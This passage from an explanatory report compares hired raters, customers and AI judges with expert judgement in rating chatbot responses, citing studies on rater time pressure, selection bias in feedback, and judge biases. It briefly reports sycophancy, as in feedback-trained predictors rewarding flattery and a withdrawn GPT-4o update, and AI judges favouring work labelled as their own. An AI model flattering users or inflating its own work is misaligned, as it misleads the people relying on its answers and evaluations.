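Experts and hired raters also give different reasons for their choices. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare detailed answers, then analysed 50 of their explanations alongside 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. But the two groups judged answers to different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left room for more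 reasons.

The crowdworkers in that comparison often favoured short, direct answers, whereas Wu and Aji's favoured long ones, so a developer can't assume that hired raters always prefer longer answers.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found gaps of very different sizes between hired raters and experts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers and three AI models imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers came from US master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and 131 college-educated lay readers then judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which came from AI. No writer judged their own work.

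When the models worked only from a prompt with sample passages, experts preferred the human's writing in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of each author it was to imitate. Experts now preferred the human's writing in 37.8% of pairs and lay readers in 31.1%, a gap of 6.7 points. The gap measured on the prompted models' writing would therefore have been a poor estimate of the gap for the fine-tuned model. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overwrought language that had put the experts off.

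Some of the gap between lay readers and experts is a matter of taste rather than error. The experts had trained in programmes similar to those of the writers they judged, and may have shared their preferences. Other lay judgements reflected missing knowledge. For example, one reader objected to the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences.

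The bias is more clearly upward when crowdworkers rate emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compared crowdworkers' and experts' ratings of 200 conversations on 21 measures, and the crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18. They often missed dismissive replies. When one supporter said that everyone wishes things were different, experts marked the remark as dismissing the other person's feelings, while one crowdworker marked it as validating them. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap with the experts, and a group of raters with an hour of training did not match the experts either.

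*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested crowdworkers on text classification rather than preference ratings. In the study, 165 US crowdworkers labeled texts from 14 earlier papers. They agreed less with the papers' human coders than AI models did, on both easy and hard tasks.

### Why hired raters' judgements differ

The obvious reason hired raters differ from experts is that they know less about the subject, and some companies make this worse by assigning people work outside their field. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors rated responses from Google's Gemini. Contractors had been free to skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, but new guidelines told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" instead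 and note that they lacked knowledge of the area.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. This is reasonable if the company keeps the partial ratings separate from the rest. If it combines them all into one score, a response with good formatting and a wrong diagnosis may score well because none of its raters could recognize the mistake.

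Checking facts also takes time, which many raters don't have. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check each pair of responses for errors, and median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, raters were supposed to go through a list of possible errors for both responses and look facts up online. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

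Raters who are paid a fixed sum per item earn less per hour when they are careful, and some employers also penalise slow work. Fortune (2023) quoted Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's products for the contractor Appen, as saying that an automated system flagged workers for taking their time. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026), a freelancer recalled that a leading AI lab had sharply cut the time allowed per task, and that she and her colleagues got no pay for tasks that took longer.

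These are individual accounts, but a survey of US data workers suggests the problem is common. According to the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, more than half of the workers who had a time estimate for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work. About 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. The union campaigns on these conditions, so its respondents may be more dissatisfied than most data workers.

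Instructions can also bias raters. Wu and Aji attribute part of the preference for long answers to their own criteria, which included the level of detail. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had first checked for a list of errors gave those errors more weight in their overall scores. When shown a response written for a different prompt, raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, as if a bad overall impression had affected all their answers.

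Finally, some hired raters do not report their own judgement. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* described a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, in which workers said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI to do their rating. One contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Ratings copied from an AI model carry that model's biases, and a developer may count them as human evidence that an AI judge is sound.

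Researchers have not established how much each cause contributes, because in most of these studies the experts were better qualified and more strictly screened than the crowdworkers, and often had more time. A study could separate the causes by giving some experts the crowdworkers' time limit and some crowdworkers the experts' time. If the experts' accuracy fell to the crowdworkers' level, the developer should pay for longer tasks before paying for credentials.

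Pay and recruitment also vary among hired raters. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic paid its US raters $16 to $21 an hour. According to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, the recruitment company Mercor offers generalists $50 an hour and pays an average of $105 across its AI training jobs. Many of those jobs require specialists. Results from Mechanical Turk in 2023 may not apply to either company's workers.

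### Where hired raters are adequate

Hired raters do best when the relevant feature is visible in the response. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had an agreement score of 0.94 out of 1 on whether a model had refused a request, and 0.64 on factual errors. In the empathy study, crowdworkers agreed with experts at least as closely as experts agreed with each other about whether a reply expressed warmth or concern.

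Hired raters are also suitable when the response is meant for people like them. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups in Xu and colleagues' comparison. A specialist may be a poor judge of whether a beginner can follow an explanation.

Hired raters may predict better than experts how the recipient of a message will feel. On six of nine measures of empathy, crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to those of the people who had asked for support. The median kappa was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. The researchers warn that crowdworkers and support-seekers may have agreed only because both groups rated generously.

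For the birthday conversation, a developer could therefore ask hired raters whether each response is clear and sounds warm, and ask psychologists whether it endorses an unverifiable view of the sister. If the hired raters must also look for factual errors, the developer should first test them on responses with planted mistakes, as Krishna and colleagues did. Six of the nine freelancers who took that test scored at least 85% and got the job.

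## How customers' ratings differ from expert judgement

Customers know what they wanted from the model, while hired raters and experts have to guess. Customers also choose whether to rate a response, and usually don't. Their ratings may differ from expert judgement because they miss a fault, because they answer a different question from the experts, or because the customers who rate responses are unlike those who don't.

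### What each signal records

| Signal | What the customer does | Who gives it | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Clicks a button under one response | A small minority, often people who are very pleased or annoyed | The point in the conversation at which people tend to click |
| Side-by-side vote | Picks the better of two answers | On public leaderboards, people who came to compare models | Unusual prompts that everyday customers would not write |
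| Satisfaction score | Rates a response or product on a scale | People willing to answer a survey | Personal leniency, and what the customer expected |
| Continued use | Sends another message, or returns another day | Every customer, without being asked | Habit, lack of alternatives, or a problem that is still unsolved |

The people who vote on a public leaderboard may use a model differently from a product's customers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared conversations from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) with those in WildChat, which came from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. The Arena conversations were shorter and contained more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

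Satisfaction scores may overstate how satisfied users are. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared users' explicit ratings with scores that an AI system derived from interviews with the same users. The explicit ratings were much more lenient, and the two sets of scores correlated only weakly. Some of the mismatch may come from the AI system misreading the interviews.

### Who leaves feedback

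Google developers rarely used the rating buttons in Cider Chat, an internal coding assistant. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of their conversations.

The researchers then used an AI model to classify the mood of the developers' follow-up messages. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, which gave them more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons. The imbalance may be a poor measure of overall satisfaction, because developers have to complain to get a better answer but can leave without replying to a good one. The model's classifications matched the researchers' own in 75% of the turns they checked.

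A low response rate would not matter much if respondents were a random sample. With 200 random ratings, the 95% interval would extend at most seven percentage points either side of the estimate. But the feedback is biased when satisfaction affects who responds. If a share *q* of customers are satisfied, and dissatisfied customers are *k* times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones, the positive share of the feedback is q / (q + k(1 − q)).

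Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a product whose feedback was 34% positive but whose true quality they estimated at 83% after correction. By the formula, dissatisfied customers would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones to produce this gap. The 83% is an estimate from the researchers' own earlier work, so the example shows how large the problem could be but doesn't establish its usual size.

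Selection can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose Models A and B each serve 10,000 customers and satisfy 80% of them. With either model, 5% of the dissatisfied customers click thumbs-down. Only 1% of B's satisfied customers click thumbs-up, compared with 2% of A's, because A is warmer. A gets 160 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, or 61.5% positive, while B gets 80 and 100, or 44.4%. Assigning customers to the models at random would not remove this 17-point gap, because the models affect which customers click.

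A developer cannot tell from the clicks alone how much of a gap comes from selection. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations, statistical models with no outside information about response rates missed the true average by 22 to 33 points. A developer can get some of that information by asking a random sample of customers for a rating and following up with those who don't answer.

Other collections of user reactions lean positive. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), explicit affirmation made up 55% to 82% of users' reactions to each of 20 models. This is a good reason not to assume that feedback always leans negative. However, the users and tasks were different from those in Cider Chat, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of who volunteers feedback.

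### Ratings that follow expectations

Customers usually know which model they are using and have heard something about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much this matters by giving some people false descriptions of a model. They recruited 162 US workers through the research platform Prolific and assigned each to one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. A web page then introduced the model under its own name or the name of a weaker or stronger model from the same family, with capability scores to match the name. The model was undersold to 54 people, accurately described to 54 and oversold to 54.

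Every participant used the model for the same three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing to a hiring manager, and inventing funny phrases from sets of letters. They rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale, and its intelligence on a seven-point scale, before and after the session.

Before using the model, participants given a description that oversold it rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average, while those given a description that undersold it rated it at 4.79. After using the model, the first group lowered their ratings and the second group raised theirs, but a smaller gap remained. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's true capability.

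The researchers then looked for what predicted the change in each person's impression. The figures below show how many standard deviations the impression moved for each standard deviation of the predictor:

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in the participant's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
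| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither figure for quality is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the quality scores came from an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, and matched human judgement only weakly. Members of the researchers' lab rated a sample of the work, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with their average ratings (0.58 for the pictures, 0.17 for the messages and 0.16 for the funny phrases). The human raters agreed with each other about as weakly, at 0.30.

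Random errors in a measure make its correlations with other variables look weaker. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, a true correlation of 0.5 between quality and changing impressions would appear as 0.15. With 162 people, the margin of error is also about 0.15, so the study can't rule out that quality mattered a fair amount. The judge may be better than 0.3 suggests, because the human average it was compared with is noisy too. The judge also detected differences between stronger and weaker models, although these were significant only for the messages and phrases, where its scores agreed least with people's.

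The paper's title also goes further than this analysis, which measured changes in impressions, not final ratings. Someone who expects an excellent model and gets one has no reason to change their high rating. Participants who started with low ratings also had more room to raise them. The evidence that descriptions affect impressions is stronger because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but it comes from a single session with the tasks in a fixed order.

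Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards. It applies less directly there, because Arena's voters compare anonymous models, though some may recognise a model by its style. The risk is greater when a company announces an upgrade and then asks customers whether the product has improved. Having customers compare the old and new models under the same name would keep the announcement from affecting one model's ratings more than the other's.

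### Emotional support that feels helpful

Customers and experts may also be judging different things, as Chi and colleagues found when they compared lay and clinically trained raters on emotional support. The lay raters' 60% detection rate for endorsement, meaning agreement with the writer's view of events or of other people, was 18 out of 30 cases, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%. The researchers measured two other behaviours in the same way, soothing the writer and reframing the situation:

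| Behaviour | Share of the cases marked by both clinical raters that lay raters caught (sensitivity) | Share of the cases marked by neither that lay raters left unmarked (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsement | 60% | 86% |

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect rater. It is between 0.45 and 0.47 for all three behaviours, so in this small sample lay majorities were about as good at telling whether endorsement was present or absent as they were with the other two. However, lay raters reported too much soothing and too little endorsement.

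Both lay and clinical raters judged endorsement inconsistently. Individual lay raters' scores for how much endorsement a response contained had a reliability of only 0.08, where 1 is perfect. The two clinical raters' agreement was 0.40 on a similar scale, so the clinical labels are an unreliable standard for this behaviour.

According to the AI judges, responses written as a close friend endorsed the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than those written as a therapist. Yet lay raters gave the two styles similar overall ratings for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4 respectively. A developer who saw only these ratings could not tell that the models' behaviour differed.

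This doesn't make the helpfulness ratings wrong. The clinical raters recorded what a response did, while the lay raters also said how helpful it seemed. Endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated badly. The researchers did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards. The 94 lay raters were not customers, and people describing their own quarrels might value endorsement more than these raters did.

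### Biases in clicks from a live product

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta developed a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained smaller models to predict how a user would react to a response, for example with a thumbs-up or by continuing the conversation. These predictors learned four biases from users' behaviour:

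- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and clicked only on the final, concrete answer. The predictors therefore favoured long answers over questions. In the birthday example, Model B would get no credit for asking whether the sister gave a reason, even if the answer made its next response much better.
- Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The predictors could then reward flattery, a problem the team compares to the one OpenAI found in ChatGPT, where it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.
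- The ratio of positive to negative feedback varied by activity, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could score well by recognising the activity without learning anything about the quality of the response.
- A user who was already happy or annoyed carried that mood into the next rating. The predictors gave too much weight to the earlier conversation and too little to the latest response.

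Differences in the share of positive feedback between tasks can also mislead a developer who only counts clicks. Suppose 90% of feedback on role-play is positive, compared with 60% on image generation. If role-play grows from 50% to 70% of all feedback and image generation makes up the rest, the overall positive share rises from 75% to 81% even if the model hasn't improved.

The team did not optimise directly on the predicted clicks, because of these biases and because an earlier version had overfitted its reward model. It used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses when choosing training examples. Preferences from trained annotators remained the main training signal.

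The report gives no size for any of the four biases, so they can serve as a list of things to check but not as corrections. The team was also trying to increase engagement, so it did not compare clicks with expert judgement. Engagement is itself ambiguous, because a developer who keeps replying may be stuck. Nie and colleagues treated a reply within ten minutes as a sign that a response was engaging, but in Cider Chat the conversations with negative messages were the longest, at about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones.

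Whether people return to a product is also a weak guide to their earlier mood. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between a developer's average mood in one four-week period and whether they used Cider Chat in the next.

### Faults that customers notice

Some evidence also supports trusting customers more. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. AI models revised the responses that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 89% of the complaints when given them and 70% when not. A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, resolved 53% and 26%.

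An AI judge then compared the two revisions. When only the revision made using the complaint had resolved it, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, counting ties as failures. The researchers conclude that AI judges are biased against the improvements users ask for, and that this bias has made user feedback look less useful than it is.

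The judge saw the original request but not the complaint, so it may have misunderstood what the user wanted rather than overlooked a fault in the response. Results from Liu and colleagues support this explanation. When their reward model saw only the original request, it preferred responses rewritten with the user's feedback over fresh answers 19% of the time. When it also saw the feedback, it preferred the rewritten responses 48% of the time.

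Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted definite errors in 2,000 responses, such as swapping cause and effect. When the larger model had fixed the error only with the help of feedback, the judge picked the corrected version only 54.6% of the time. This is better evidence that AI judges miss real faults. It does not show that customers would have found the errors, because the feedback came from an AI model with information about them. On the real complaints, the automated check of whether a revision had worked agreed poorly with a human annotator (kappa = 0.24).

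Feedback is more useful when it includes a reason. In the experiment with planted errors, telling the smaller model how to fix the problem raised its success rate by about 32 points, while saying only that the response was wrong raised it by about 10. A thumbs-down is closer to the second, so adding a short comment box may help more than collecting many extra clicks.

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical about training on what users say. Positive feedback was rare in their data, and some of it praised a model for complying with a harmful request. They trained two small models on responses rewritten to address users' complaints, and compared them with models trained on fresh answers to the same requests. The models trained on rewritten responses scored higher in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lower in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed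 requests. An AI judge scored both tests. It may have missed some improvements, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would expect, but it did register gains on MT-Bench, so missed improvements do not fully explain the lower WildBench scores.

### When the customer is the right authority

Many complaints are about taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A chef could judge whether the first recipe was good, but only the user knew it had to be vegan. A developer who counted this feedback as a rating error would be treating the user's preference as a mistake.

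Customers know best what their goals and tastes are and how a response made them feel. They may also know best what happened next, such as whether a suggested repair worked. On these questions, developers should test experts' predictions against what customers report. But customers' tastes differ, so an average rating can hide two groups who want opposite things.

Customers are not authorities on facts they can't check. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. A thumbs-up mixes such mistakes with genuine preferences, and whoever receives it can't separate them.

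More specific questions can help. The woman whose sister cancelled can say whether she wanted advice or only sympathy, and whether the response made her feel better. If the product asks her again a week later, she may be able to say whether she is glad she followed the advice. She also knows far more about her sister than any psychologist reading the conversation, but the psychologist can better judge whether Model A had enough information to call the sister selfish.

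## How AI judges differ from experts

An AI judge can rate every response, often for a few cents or less each, while most customers never rate any. The judge's errors depend on its model, the developer's instructions and the task.

### How a developer sets up a judge

For the birthday conversation, a developer would write a prompt containing the woman's message, one or both responses, and the criteria. The criteria may be a single question, such as which response is better, or a list that includes whether a response endorses a claim nobody can check. The judge then picks a winner or scores one response on a scale. Some developers add worked examples or ask for reasons before the verdict. The prompt also specifies the answer's format, often JSON, which a program can read to count the verdicts.

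### Agreement with people since 2023

MT-Bench, released in 2023, did much to make AI judges popular. Its creators reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human judgement more than 80% of the time, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026). They also named three biases that researchers still study: favouring responses in a certain position on the page, longer responses and the judge's own text.

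Later work showed how much agreement depends on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items. On datasets where raters chose categories, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters averaged a kappa of 0.28. Kappa was 0.84 for whether a response followed instructions, but −0.24, worse than chance, for the safety of chatbot conversations. On graded scales, all the models matched non-experts' ratings more closely than experts', a pattern Jha later found in MultiPref too. The models also agreed with people more about human writing than about machine-generated text, which is what developers usually need to judge.

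Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the difference to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. If A, B and ties are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The percentages leave out items that people called a tie, while the kappas appear to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.49 would mean agreement on about 66% of all items, and the judges must do much worse on ties.

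Judges are better at recognising a correct answer. On JudgeBench, a separate test of 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.6% of the time, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only 66.4%. Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge's good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

### Clinical advice in Rwanda

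*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) compared how five AI judges and six Rwandan clinicians rated answers to questions written by community health workers. The answers came from five AI models and local clinicians. The researchers count 524 query-response pairs, but each question had up to six answers, so there were about 3,000 answers to rate.

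Two clinicians scored each response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then discussed with a supervisor any scores that were more than one point apart. The AI judges received the same criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to let response length influence them. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

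| Rater | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Odds of a higher score, relative to clinicians | Effect of length on the odds of a higher score | Effect of sharing a model family with the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 0.88 | × 2.57 | Not reported |
| MedGemma | 3 | Above 1 | × 1.11 | × 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.33 | × 1.20 | × 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 5.81 | × 3.38 | × 1.66 |
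| GPT-OSS | 0 | Above 1 | × 1.98 | × 1.05 |
| Clinicians | – | 1 | × 1.20 | × 2.65 (for answers by people) |

The length column gives the effect of one extra standard deviation of length.

All five AI judges gave virtually every response a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw bias in some. Developers can't use such uniform scores to tell which response is better. The judges did not fail in the same way on the related question of whether a response showed an understanding of the local context.

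A clinician's rating cost $9.17 per response, compared with about $0.12 for Claude, the most expensive AI judge, which is a 75-fold difference. For four of the five AI judges, ratings differed more from the clinicians' ratings when the responses were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, although the change was uncertain for Gemini.

The judges in these results used a simple, untuned prompt. Williams and colleagues think that giving the judges Rwandan clinical guidelines might reduce their disagreement with the clinicians. They also point out that the clinicians' consensus may be wrong in some of these disagreements.

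HealthBench reported a more favourable result, with GPT-4.1 agreeing with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The benchmark's criteria may explain this. Physicians wrote yes-or-no criteria for particular conversations, such as whether a response states a medicine's dose. Applying these requires less judgement than rating how well a response understands the local context on a five-point scale.

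### Position

An AI judge reads two responses as one piece of text, so their order can affect its verdict. Researchers measure this position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Without the bias, the first response should win half the time. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, the first response's win rate differed from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 19.2 points, for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B.

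A judge's position bias can vary greatly between tasks. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from choosing each position 50% of the time. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when Haiku compared summaries from SummEval in both orders, it chose the second one shown both times in 794 cases and the first one shown both times in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the second both times in 68 cases and the first both times in 38.

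*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, but it used pairs of identical responses. A judge can easily recognise these as a tie, so the test may miss bias on responses that differ but are about equally good.

Repeating the same question doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in Norman and colleagues' tests, yet it scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability because it kept favouring the same position. Swapping the order of the answers does reveal the bias, but verdicts can also change at random. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the verdicts of three small judges were inconsistent after a swap for 25% to 76% of pairs. To distinguish bias from randomness, a developer needs to count how many of these changes favour each position.

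Showing an AI judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the results cancels the position effect in a win rate. But if the judge always picks the second response, every pair averages to a tie, and the results give no information about quality.

### Length

Longer responses often contain more useful information, so a judge that favours them isn't necessarily biased. The Rwanda study allows a fairer comparison because clinicians rated the same responses. If a response has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or more, the odds in the table imply that a response one standard deviation longer would have a 55% chance with the clinicians or GPT-5, and a 77% chance with Gemini. Four of the five judges were also too lenient about irrelevant content, but showed no such pattern for missing information.

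Soumik measured length bias with 50 pairs of responses in which one was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other without being improved. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge picked the longer response minus the share where it picked the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the shorter response was cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

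Norman and colleagues found much less length bias. The correlation between the difference in length between answers and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, since judges that reward complete answers should show some correlation with length. The researchers used only one prompt and one measure, and they warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared.

AI judges also seem to treat length and verbosity as nearly the same thing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three AI judges rated every response for verbosity, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the models, the judges' average ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

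Much of that gap may come from noise in the human verbosity ratings, which had a reliability of only .31. Dividing the observed correlation of .44 by the square root of .31 gives an estimated correlation of .79 for perfectly reliable ratings. Because these ratings measured verbosity rather than quality, they don't show how much length affects quality ratings. A developer can estimate that effect with regressions that hold other features constant.

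### Formatting

Chatbots often write in markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings, bold text and bullet points. Soumik gave the judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. On the same scale as for length, the bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

Markdown can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. But on 30 of the pairs, four of the five AI judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is very small, though the gap for the most biased judge is 40 points. If Model A uses bullet points and Model B writes paragraphs, a developer should put both responses in the same format before judging their content.

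### Leniency and harshness

In the Rwanda study, Gemini was too generous on eight of the 11 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. If clinicians gave half of all responses a score of at least 4, the odds in the table imply that Gemini would give 85% of them such a score and GPT-5 only 25%, so neither would be suitable for checking whether a medical chatbot meets a minimum score.

In a different set of tests, newer AI judges tended to score more harshly than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used nine collections of human ratings, seven of which were mostly on graded scales. On six of those seven, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all gave lower average scores than people did. The gap was largest for essays by English learners, where 36.3% of human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any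 AI judge's ratings.

The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the criteria, such as how much to forgive a learner's grammar. If so, better instructions might remove some of the harshness, but the researchers haven't tested this.

A judge that scores every response one point too high still ranks them correctly. Leniency changes a ranking when it varies between models or topics, or when many responses get the top score and the judge can no longer tell them apart.

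### Preference for its own text

A model that scores its own responses above other models' may be favouring itself, or its responses may be better. Researchers need an independent measure of quality to separate the two. Suppose experts prefer a model's responses in 60% of comparisons, and the same model, acting as judge, prefers them in 70%. Some of the ten-percentage-point difference may reflect a preference for length or markdown rather than for its own work.

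In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues at KAIST (2026) tried to remove writing style as a factor by having ten models choose from prewritten story elements, such as events and characters. Each model picked 20 of 200 elements that would work well together, and did this 30 times. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one.

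Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. The largest gap, 1.09 points, was for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model in which each score depends on the judge's severity, the quality of the selecting model's work, and whether the judge is scoring its own selections. The estimated self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 points when the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost every selection one of two neighbouring scores.

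The result depends partly on that exclusion. An alternative analysis kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. It found no significant average effect but large differences between judges, so some may favour their own work while others mark it down. No people rated the selections, so "quality" here means what AI judges liked. The models also wrote no text, so the experiment can't rule out a preference for a familiar writing style.

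In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections as either the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on average when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges showed this bias. Six both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

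The effect was weaker for full research proposals, at about 0.2 points out of 10 on the overall score, and a "self" label slightly lowered feasibility scores. A developer can avoid this bias by removing names and any wording that identifies the source.

Labels that suggest authority can have a similar effect. Chae and colleagues cite research in which AI judges most favoured work labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then an AI model's, then an unknown source's. In another study they cite, the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

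Experts may also favour answers written by people. In the Rwanda study, clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher score to an answer written by a person, a larger effect than any AI judge showed for its own model family. The human answers may have been better in ways the AI judges missed. But if the clinicians recognised and favoured human writing, the reference labels contain that bias, and an unbiased AI judge will appear biased against human answers.

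### Answer format

The form of an AI judge's answer can change its verdict even when the criteria stay the same. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Suppose such a model assigns a response a 40% probability of deserving a 1, and 30% each for 2 and 3. The most likely score is 1, but the average is 1.9, which rounds to 2.

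Averaging raised the accuracy of Jev, one of these models, on chatbot replies from 56.2% to 66.7%. It lowered the accuracy of Perplexity's Decider on another set of replies from 57.8% to 48.9%. The comparison is imperfect because only the first format let the models decline to answer.

Judges that write text are also sensitive to the prompt's layout. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria affects their scores. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, using one fixed order instead of a balanced mix of orders changed the top-ranked response for 21% to 38% of prompts.

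Some changes to the prompt help. Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to score five criteria and reason step by step, showed it each pair of responses in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts differed. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points to 69.5%. Part of the gain may come from recording more ties, which are common in the human labels. Developers need to test the judge in the exact format they will use, and again after any change.

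### Why a panel vote keeps shared errors

A panel of judges can correct one judge's mistake only when most of the others get that item right. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of pairs. If instead all three are wrong on the same 8% of pairs and make their remaining errors independently, the majority is wrong on about 8.1%.

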